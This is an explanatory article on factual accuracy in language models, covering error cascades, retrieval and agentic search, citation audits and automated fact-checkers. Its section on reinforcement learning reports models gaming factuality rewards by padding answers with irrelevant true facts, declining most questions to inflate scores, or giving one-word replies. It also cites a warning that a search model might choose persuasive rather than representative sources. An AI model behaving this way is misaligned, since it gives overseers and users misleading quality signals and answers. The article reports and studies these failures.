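### Errors that lead to more errors

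In longer texts, an early error can cause later ones, because the model predicts each new token from everything it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in three families of open models, using Claude with web search to check most of the claims. In texts by Qwen3 8B that contained both true and false claims, 50% of claims that followed a false one were false, compared with 29% of those that followed a true one. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

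That pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a text may simply have reached a subject the model knows little about. To investigate further, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one that read the same text. For every token x that the model might write next, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log s(x)

where p is the model's probability for the token and s is the stronger model's. The average of δ over the model's own predictions shows how far the two models differ overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, shows how unevenly they differ from one token to another. The two add up exactly:

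average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Suppose a model gives the years 1961 and 1962 a probability of 50% each, while a stronger model gives them 90% and 10%. The disagreement is −0.59 for 1961 and 1.61 for 1962, with an average of 0.51 and a variance of 1.21. If the stronger model also gave them 50% each, the average and variance would both be zero. The weaker model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to calculate the variance.

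For this reason, Chakrabarti describes the risk as invisible to the model. After a false claim began, the model's uncertainty about its next token fell halfway back to normal in less than one token, while the spread of disagreement took three to five tokens. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. A method that reads the model's internal activity, like the probe in *Inside-Out*, might still detect the risk, but this experiment didn't test one.

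### Reducing the spread of disagreement

Chakrabarti then intervened. The stronger model ran alongside the weaker one, and whenever its preferred token was unusually improbable under the weaker model, the program adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for the next few tokens:

new probability of x ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from μ, in either direction. The ν term then restores the average to its original value, so the adjustment reduces the variance without bringing the two models closer on average.

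With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the text fell by 35–74%. It fell from 35% to 13% for Qwen3 8B and from 61% to 39% for OLMo 3 7B. The responses stayed almost the same length and made nearly as many claims, so the models weren't just saying less. Increasing the variance in the Qwen and OLMo models brought little or no improvement, which suggests that the gains came from reducing the variance rather than from the disturbance itself.

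This is the study's best evidence that choices made during generation cause false claims, but it is weaker evidence that the models knew the truth. The stronger model determined when the method intervened and which tokens it made less likely, so some of that model's knowledge may have reached the text. Chakrabarti argues that this doesn't happen, because the adjustment also suppresses tokens that the stronger model especially favours. Even so, the method requires a stronger model. The samples were also small, with 20 to 23 texts for each Qwen and OLMo model, and choosing the best setting afterwards makes the effect look larger.

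A second experiment reduced the variance only between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. This range is probably too high, because the comparison included only cases in which the second claim had been false, and regenerating the text without the adjustment would also have corrected some of them.

### Whether larger models are less reliable

The title of Chakrabarti's paper makes a stronger claim, that reliability falls as models grow. This claim depends on a relative measure, the percentage by which the rate of false claims rises between the start and end of a response. On biographies from the FActScore test, the rate for Qwen3 32B rises from 13.8% to about 45%, an increase of 230%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model starts at 97%, so its rate can hardly rise.

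The next table shows Qwen3's rates on LongFact++, which covers a wider range of topics. The final rates and percentage-point rises are calculated from the published starting rates and relative rises.

| Parameters | False at the start | False at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
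| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

In percentage points, the rise peaks at 4 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model has the largest relative rise mainly because it starts with few errors, and it makes fewer false claims than every smaller model both at the start and at the end. On FActScore, however, the largest model also has the largest rise in percentage points, about 32, and its final error rate of about 36% is higher than the 14-billion-parameter model's.

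Larger models are generally more reliable, but their advantage shrinks over the course of a long answer. Some of the decline may come from the order in which facts appear, since a biography usually begins with the best-known ones. The accuracy of a long answer's opening is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest.

### An experiment to decide between the views

The dispute with Yona and colleagues is about how much a model's internal activity reveals about its confident errors. The Volvo example shows that a model can have a useful internal signal even when it assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Nobody has shown how common such cases are among frontier models' confident errors.

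A model can encode the right answer, give a wrong one, and have no indication that it was wrong. Calderon and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider how a model should choose which questions to reason about, because the model would have to detect that its first attempt at recall had failed.

An experiment to decide the matter could combine methods that already exist:

1. Choose an open model whose training text researchers can search. Collect questions about long-tail facts that appear in this text, and similar questions about facts published after training ended, which the model can't have learned.
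2. Keep the questions that the model answers wrongly in the same way every time, so that semantic entropy gives no warning. Add a set that it answers correctly just as consistently.
3. Train a probe on some kinds of fact, such as authors and spouses, and test it on others, such as dates and places. This would show whether it detects errors in general or has only learned what plausible answers look like.
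4. Measure how many right answers the model would lose if it used the probe to withhold four fifths of the wrong ones.
5. Train the model to recall facts better without teaching it those in the test, and check whether it begins to state the right answers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) has a suitable design, which uses reinforcement learning and requires direct answers, so that the model can't reason its way to them.

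If models know the answers but fail to say them, the probe should rank the right answer first much more often for facts in the training text than for later facts, and the extra training should get models to state the earlier facts but not the later ones. If the signal is absent, the probe should do little better than chance on these consistent errors, and withholding most of them would also mean withholding a large share of the right answers.

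The result could also fall between the two, with a probe that recognises wrong answers but cannot identify the right ones. Such a probe would help a model abstain but not answer. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several model sizes, because *Inside-Out* covers only small models. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures made up a growing share of errors as the models became larger and encoded more facts.

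## The view that facts should come from outside the model

Better recall can't help with a fact the model never learned. Supporters of grounding want the model to look facts up when someone asks for them, and to use its own weights mainly for understanding the question and reading the sources.

The clearest argument for this view is that facts change. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Patrick Lewis and colleagues tested a system that answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, using one copy from 2016 and another from 2018. They asked it about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. The system got about 70% right when the copy matched the year in the question, and 12% or less when it didn't. Swapping the copy updated the answers without new training, whereas the small models that Davidson and colleagues trained on new answers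 still accepted the old ones. Search also covers events after training ends. *LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an experiment on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared answers about 2025 US Supreme Court cases with and without search, and showed how models without it made things up.

Rare facts are also easier to store outside the model. A model has to see a fact many times in training to store it well, while a search index needs only one copy of a document. That document can even be a private contract that no developer could train on. Readers can also open a cited source and check it, instead of having only the model's tone to judge by, as they do with a closed-book answer.

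Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed building models around this idea. His "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters and give up most encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for skill at reasoning and using tools. In his example, it wouldn't know when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and look up the date. This looks feasible because, in Li's comparison of open models, small models have become much better at reasoning without storing more facts.

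### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and gives them to the model along with the question.

Jackson and colleagues supply a good test question: which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law? The Privy Council, in London, is the final court of appeal for some British territories and Commonwealth countries. A loss is too "remote" to claim if it is too loosely connected to the breach of contract. The answer is *Attorney General of the Virgin Islands v Global Water Associates*.

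The system that Lewis and colleagues built weighed each passage by how well it matched the question:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Here is how that could work for the Privy Council question, with invented numbers.

| Passage | Weight | Chance of the right answer given this passage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 judgment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
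| A textbook chapter on an 1854 case | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| An article on a 2008 case | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of the right answer is 0.57. If the search had missed the judgment, it could have been at most 0.1, however well the model read the other two passages. Most later systems skip the sum and put the best passages straight into the prompt, but they depend on the search in the same way.

### Agentic search

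Basic RAG searches once, before the model starts to answer. In agentic search, the model runs the search itself and can try again if the results look poor. An early example was WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search, follow links and collect quotations in a text-only browser. Human judges preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. Its developers warned that a capable model might learn to pick sources that people find convincing, even if the evidence as a whole supported a different answer.

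A modern search agent can go wrong at any of six steps, as the Privy Council question shows.

1. Deciding to search. If a famous case comes to mind, the model may answer from memory. It might name *The Achilleas*, a well-known case on remoteness that the House of Lords decided in 2008.
2. Writing the query. A search for cases on remoteness of damage brings up dozens. Jackson and colleagues had to add the court and the year to their own question because the original version was ambiguous in just this way.
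3. Ranking the results. The search engine may put a popular study guide on *Hadley v Baxendale*, the 1854 case that law students learn, above the judgment itself.
4. Reading. The judgment explains that arbitrators had found the company's lost profits too remote, and only later that the Privy Council disagreed. A model that stops early gets the outcome backwards.
5. Answering. The model may name the right case and then add a detail from memory, such as a sum of money, that the judgment doesn't contain.
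6. Citing. It may attach a link to the judgment to a sentence that the judgment doesn't support.

If each step succeeded 95% of the time and nothing corrected a failure, 74% of answers would get through all six steps (0.95<sup>6</sup>). An agent can do better because it can notice a bad result and search again, but it can't easily do this at the last three steps, where the output looks finished and has a link attached.

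Finding the right page is still a common problem. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports on a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI asked six popular models with search tools questions about the news. The models had the most trouble finding relevant reports.

### Whether citations support the text

A link reassures readers whether or not the linked page supports the sentence. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked how well citations supported the answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to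 33% of their responses, even though these tools search collections of real legal documents.

These audits tested systems that are now old. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that tests whole conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite its sources in the text of its answers.

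The researchers used 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects. A program sampled five claims from every response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. For each claim, it searched the web, opened the full source, including PDFs, and checked whether the cited source existed with the right details and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

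An example on the *HalluHard* project page shows why it matters to read the cited source. A model's response includes the claim that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge, with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real and the citation is correct, but the claim is false because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

Programming answers needed a different method, because a function may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. GPT-5-mini with web search checked each answer as a whole and marked it as hallucinated if it contained any made-up installation step, import or function call.

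The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
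| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus, and no other setup did as well. The gain was largest for research and medicine, where the models had the most trouble citing from memory. In two of the eight comparisons, search made the result worse by 2 and 3 points, differences small enough to be chance. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google also found search helps on its own factuality test, and notes that Google's model scored highest.

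The 60% figure for Opus without search shows how often a reader who followed a citation would fail to find support for the claim. It doesn't mean that most of the claims are false, because *HalluHard* also counts a true claim with a garbled reference as a hallucination, and models without search have to produce every reference from memory.

When models can search, most of their remaining failures are claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they relied on whatever else they found. They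 think the two models may differ because Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If so, GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it cited better sources that it couldn't read.

In the subjects that required citations, models hallucinated more with each follow-up question, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. In programming, models hallucinated less as the conversation went on, probably because the requests moved from broad tasks to small fixes.

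More reasoning helped some models but not others. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, though the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus stayed near 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning also produced longer answers with more references, which created more chances for error.

All of these models are from 2025, and the researchers could test only two of them with search. They left out Gemini's search because their checking program could not open the links it returned. The results are good evidence that search helps and that models still misread sources when they use it, but the exact rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

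### Answering from supplied documents

Users often skip the search and give the model the documents themselves. Any error must then come from reading or answering.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a test of knowledge retrieval called RIKER. It starts from the answers, whereas the makers of most tests start from real documents and pay people to work out the right answers. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property from whom and for how much, then uses templates to write leases that contain those facts. The database keeps the leases consistent with one another, so the test can include questions that span several of them, such as how much total monthly rent one landlord collects. The database also records what the leases leave out, so the test can include questions about missing information,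 where any specific answer is a fabrication.

This design avoids some common problems. The documents didn't exist before the test, so no model can have memorised them, and the answers don't need to be judged by a language model. Roig cites research that found 12 kinds of bias in such judges, and reports that a widely used RAG scoring tool agreed only moderately with people. *HalluHard* uses a language model as judge, so it is exposed to these weaknesses.

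RIKER tested 33 models on more than 21 billion tokens of text. The best got over 80% of answers right when given 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 words. Performance dropped significantly beyond that length, although many of the models are supposed to handle far more. Some models had fabrication rates above 70% at longer lengths. Questions that required combining several documents were much harder than questions about one.

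As in closed-book tests, the models that were best at finding facts weren't always good at reporting that a fact was absent. A company that chooses a model because it always finds the right contract clause may still get an invented one when the contract has no such clause.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. His invented leases are also tidier than real files. He claims only that a system that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents, and that passing doesn't guarantee success, which seems about right. The drop at longer lengths still poses a dilemma for anyone who builds a search system. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also gives the model more text to read, which makes mistakes more likely.

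Newer models seem to have improved on the simplest version of the task. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a figure that didn't appear in a long document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided making one up 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, which may have made the task easier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, so the problem persists even among leading models.

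More elaborate retrieval is not a reliable fix either. GraphRAG, a popular method, first turns the documents into a network of linked facts. Roig cites tests with known answers in which it generally did worse than ordinary RAG, although language-model judges had rated it highly.

### When a source contradicts the model

A model that reads a source may already have learned a different answer in training. If it always uses the source's answer, any bad page can mislead it, but searching is pointless if it always keeps the answer it learned.

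Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested this in *ClashEval* (2024). They asked six models questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and supplied text in which they had changed the answer. Results varied widely between models, and the worst performer replaced its own correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt it when they had low confidence in their own answer.

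That is sensible behaviour up to a point. A reader who half remembers a dose should defer to a printed one, but be suspicious if the printed dose is a hundred times too large. Small errors still get through, though, and even a small error in a drug dose may matter. A model also can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the source is wrong or the world has changed since training. The date on the page helps with facts that change, such as who is prime minister, but not with fixed ones, such as the boiling point of a chemical.

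Mallen, Asai and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem when the sources were honest. On about 10% of PopQA questions, a version of GPT-3 answered correctly without help but incorrectly when given retrieved text. In most of these cases, the search had found the wrong passage.

Machine-written pages make the choice harder. Suppose a model guesses a founding year, someone publishes the text, and another model later cites that page for the year. The citation is real and the page supports the claim, so a check like the one in *HalluHard* could pass it even if the year is wrong. Ten pages copied from the same guess would also look like ten sources in agreement.

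Defenders of grounding reasonably answer that people had to deal with unreliable sources long before AI. A system can prefer a court's own website to a blog, or trace a figure back to where it first appeared. It can also name its source in the sentence. "The 2019 guideline gives a limit of 5 mg" can be true even if the guideline is wrong, and the reader can see where the limit came from. But ranking sources by reliability takes knowledge that a model has to carry in its weights, such as which journals are serious and which agencies publish the original data.

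### How much a model must know in order to search

Karpathy's proposal faces the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs stored knowledge to use tools well, because it will write a poor query if it doesn't recognise an acronym or a piece of context. They expect stored knowledge to remain important until smaller models have enough of it, and enough skill with tools, to handle real work.

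A model also has to recognize when it needs to search, and its own uncertainty is the obvious signal. A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests where this signal fails. They wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers, others about real but obscure ones, such as works from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models often declined the questions about invented things but guessed more on the obscure ones, perhaps because a few mentions in the training data made the subject seem familiar. Karpathy's example depends on the opposite reaction, in which a model that vaguely recognizes a name looks it up.

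The AA-Omniscience results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got only 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. GPT-5's figures, as noted earlier, were 39% and 81%. Suppose each model searched only when it would otherwise have failed to commit to an answer, and that searching then gave the right answer 80% of the time. (The 80% is invented, and the estimate counts partially correct answers as failures to commit.)

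| Per 100 questions | Right from memory | Wrong from memory | Searched | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 48 |

Haiku ends up well ahead although it knows less than half as much, because it uses the search tool for most of the questions it can't answer itself. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that models with little knowledge but good reliability may suit work with tools. This is the best argument for a small model that looks things up, provided that it searches instead of guessing when it lacks an answer. Under the same assumptions, a model that searched for every question would get 80 right, so the simplest remedy for a model that guesses when it should search is to make it search every time.

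The objection is that looking up every fact takes too much reading. A short biography might contain 30 factual claims. If the model read three 2,000-token pages for each claim, it would read 180,000 tokens to write about 1,000. The user would have to wait, and unless the system discarded old pages along the way, the context would reach the lengths at which RIKER found serious problems.

In 2022, Mallen and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the system searched only when the subject of a question was unpopular, and otherwise answered from memory. This required fewer searches than searching every time and was also more accurate, because it avoided some of the cases in which a bad passage turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The system judges popularity by page views, so it doesn't depend on the model recognizing what it doesn't know. It would still miss obscure facts about famous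 subjects, such as founding years.

Small models also have to be able to use the text they retrieve. Llama 3.1 8B missed about a third of the questions in Lin and colleagues' test even when given the right article. Newer models of that size are probably better at this, but a cognitive core would depend on this skill for nearly every fact it stated.

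## The view that claims should be checked after they are written

*HalluHard* showed that even with search, models attach real citations to sentences the sources don't support. Supporters of verification therefore want a separate check of the finished text.

One argument for checking claims after they are written is that checking is often easier than writing. The writer of a biography has to recall or find every fact about the subject, while a checker starts from a definite claim, such as a year of birth, and may need only one good document to settle it. Another argument is that developers can improve a checker without changing the writer. They can give it a better search engine or a larger model, and then use it on text from any source. Checking against outside evidence can also expose an error that a model repeats every time, which comparing its answers with each other would miss.

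### Checking a short biography

Here is a biography of an invented botanist:

> Ilka Dorrin was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged in 1921. She later taught in Toronto for twenty years. Her lectures were unforgettable.

A typical checker works in five steps.

1. Split the text into atomic claims. The first sentence contains four, about Dorrin's nationality, profession, birthplace and year of birth.
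2. Make each claim self-contained. "She taught there for twenty years" becomes "Ilka Dorrin taught in Toronto for twenty years", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful. Some checkers also drop opinions, such as the remark about the lectures.
3. Find evidence for each claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A language model usually does this.
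5. Compute a score.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dorrin was Hungarian | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| Dorrin was a botanist | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| Dorrin was born in Szeged | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| Dorrin was born in 1921 | The obituary gives 1912 | Unsupported |
| Dorrin taught in Toronto | A university page agrees | Supported |
| Dorrin taught in Toronto for twenty years | None found | Unsupported |

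The usual score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, which here is 4/6, or 67%. Many checkers give the two unsupported claims the same label, even though the year is probably wrong and the twenty years may well be true.

Precision also takes no account of what the text leaves out. A score called F1@K corrects for this by setting a target of K supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims and P is precision:

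Recall = S/K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall)

With a target of eight claims, the biography has a recall of 50% and an F1@K of 57%. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises precision to 100% and F1@K to 67%. Deleting everything except Dorrin's nationality also raises precision to 100% but lowers F1@K to 22%.

### How well automated checkers agree with people

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this approach to biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems. They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Freelancers compared each claim with Wikipedia and found support for 42% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. When two freelancers checked the same text, they agreed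 on 88% to 96% of the labels.

The human checks cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. The best variant for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Its error rate on individual claims was higher than that gap, because false claims it passed and true claims it failed cancelled out in the average.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of questions that need answers several paragraphs long, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks the answers. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards those it classifies as irrelevant and runs up to five Google searches for each of the rest. According to *HalluLens* (2025), larger models generally do better on LongFact.

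In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with their own checker, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and their majority verdict decided its label.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
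| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checked claims against so little source material. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected it because the director's name appears on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting snippets. Even BAFE disagreed with people on about one claim in nine, although biographies are among the easier texts to check.

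Later checkers are designed to search less and read more of each source. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one called FaStFact, which skips the search when it is confident about a claim and otherwise reads long passages instead of snippets. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to do every step of checking, including grouping related claims and storing evidence for reuse. *SAGE* (2026) uses an agent that summarises what it has found and then refines its next search.

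These methods suit simple facts better than technical research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a checker for long research reports. It uses the whole report as context, retrieves documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. On their own test, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE.

### The generation-verification gap

Davidson and colleagues also tested the claim that checking is easier than writing, without using any search. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. After every pass through this text, the researchers asked the models to state each fact and to judge a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Models tend to agree with whatever a user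 suggests, so the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

Generation = share of questions answered correctly

Verification = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's verification score and its generation score. It overstates the advantage of checking, because random guessing would score 50% on verification and almost nothing on generation, so Davidson and colleagues also report verification with the score from guessing subtracted.

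All eight models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could state them. With more exposure, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had one at the end. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts but kept much of their ability to recognise them. A likely reason is that verifying a fact requires only a choice between "true" and "false", while stating a name requires getting every token right.

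Frontier models show the same pattern. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's judgments of the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2% of the time. In the other 28% of cases, it accepts both or neither. When it accepts only one score, that score is right about 97% of the time.

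This works only if someone proposes the right score. It helps most with facts with moderate coverage, since models could neither state nor recognise most old lottery numbers, but could do both for most recent share prices. This may explain why an earlier study found no gap on Natural Questions, whose questions are about well-known things.

The gap takes a different form when a fact changes. The open models mentioned earlier learned the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model can switch to the new answer when it has to give only one, yet accept both when it judges each separately. Frontier models showed traces of this with the weekly Billboard song chart. They rejected a random song from the top ten more often than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A checker that relies on memory is therefore least reliable on facts that have changed, which a writer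 is also likely to get wrong.

Caution may not carry over from writing to checking either. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most questions on subjects with little coverage, which was sensible, since it answered none of them correctly. But no model, including Nano, ever declined to judge a statement, and Nano's verification score was 39%, worse than chance. Davidson and colleagues think its refusals were probably a deliberate choice in post-training. If developers taught it to decline only open questions, that would explain why it didn't decline true-or-false ones. One Gemini model accepted a set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts are usually accurate. A developer who uses a small model as a cheap checker may get guesses from a model that would have declined to write the claim.

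### Using a checker to train the writer

If a program can score a text for accuracy, developers can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this with two reasoning models of 7 billion parameters. Their reward has three parts:

- Format: +1 if the output has the required layout, −1 if not.
- Answer: +2 if it is correct, +1 if the model declines, −1 if it is wrong.
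- Facts: the share of atomic claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1.

Without the facts term, a model with probability q of being right expects 3q − 1 points from answering and 1 point from declining, so it should answer only if q is above two thirds.

On 300 questions from SimpleQA, training made one model more cautious without adding to its knowledge. Its wrong answers fell from 78% to 58% and its refusals rose from 20% to 41%, but it answered five questions correctly both before and after training.

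Most of this gain came from giving credit for "I don't know", and checking the claims contributed little. Training with only the format and answer rewards brought wrong answers down to 61%, so the facts reward accounts for at most three further percentage points, or nine questions. With only the facts and format rewards, 81% of answers were wrong. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the facts reward raised wrong answers from 41% to 58%.

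Longer answers need a different reward, because no single reply is correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a checker that extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google for evidence. It normally takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training, so they rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. With F supported claims out of a total of T, their reward is

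F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

where J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

Without the detail term, a model can score higher by saying less. Suppose it is sure to get ten facts right and would get 30 of the next 40 right. If it states only the ten, the first term is 10/11, or 0.91. If it states all 50, the term falls to 40/51, or 0.78. Adding the detail term with λ at 0.1 brings the totals to 1.15 and 1.16, so the longer answer scores slightly higher. Real models show a similar trade-off between length and precision. Zhao and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mostly because the model ran out of facts it knew well and not because early errors caused later ones.

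A model can also fill its answer with safe facts. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how the choice of reward affected Llama 3.1 8B's average results on six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the new answer better than the original model's.

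| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail led to the highest precision but the least useful answers, because the model added general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues chose to reward precision and relevance in their main model. Its precision rose by 23 points, and its helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, did not fall. No people checked the answers, and VeriScore was used for both training and final testing, though with different underlying models.

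In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently retrained models with five methods, including these two, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. When they applied all five to the same base model, none significantly improved on it, apart from two results on long answers. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, but they used about a tenth of the published training, so this doesn't refute the original result.

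Their findings about what the rewards encourage are more informative. With Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. The published KnowRL model declined most SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because the measure excluded declined questions. A model trained with another method, FAITH, had learned from short trivia answers and gave one-word replies to requests for long texts. Changing the source of evidence or the model that judged the answers affected the scores more than any training method did.

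Some developers try to prevent these shortcuts by adding terms to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. These may help, but the detail term in Chen and colleagues' reward, which was also meant to prevent a shortcut, encouraged padding. A higher score from an automated checker is weak evidence of better answers until people have read some of those answers.

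### False claims that pass and true claims that fail

A model that checks claims from memory will accept any error it has also learned. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check biographies without looking anything up, it estimated precision at 90% for its own biographies and 82% for InstructGPT's, while people put the figures at 58% and 42%. Giving ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia lowered its estimates to 65% and 48%, which removed most of the overestimate.

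Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope, because different models can make the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash the same false statements. Both models accepted 17% of the false basketball scores. They were both wrong about the same false share price 3.3 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated.

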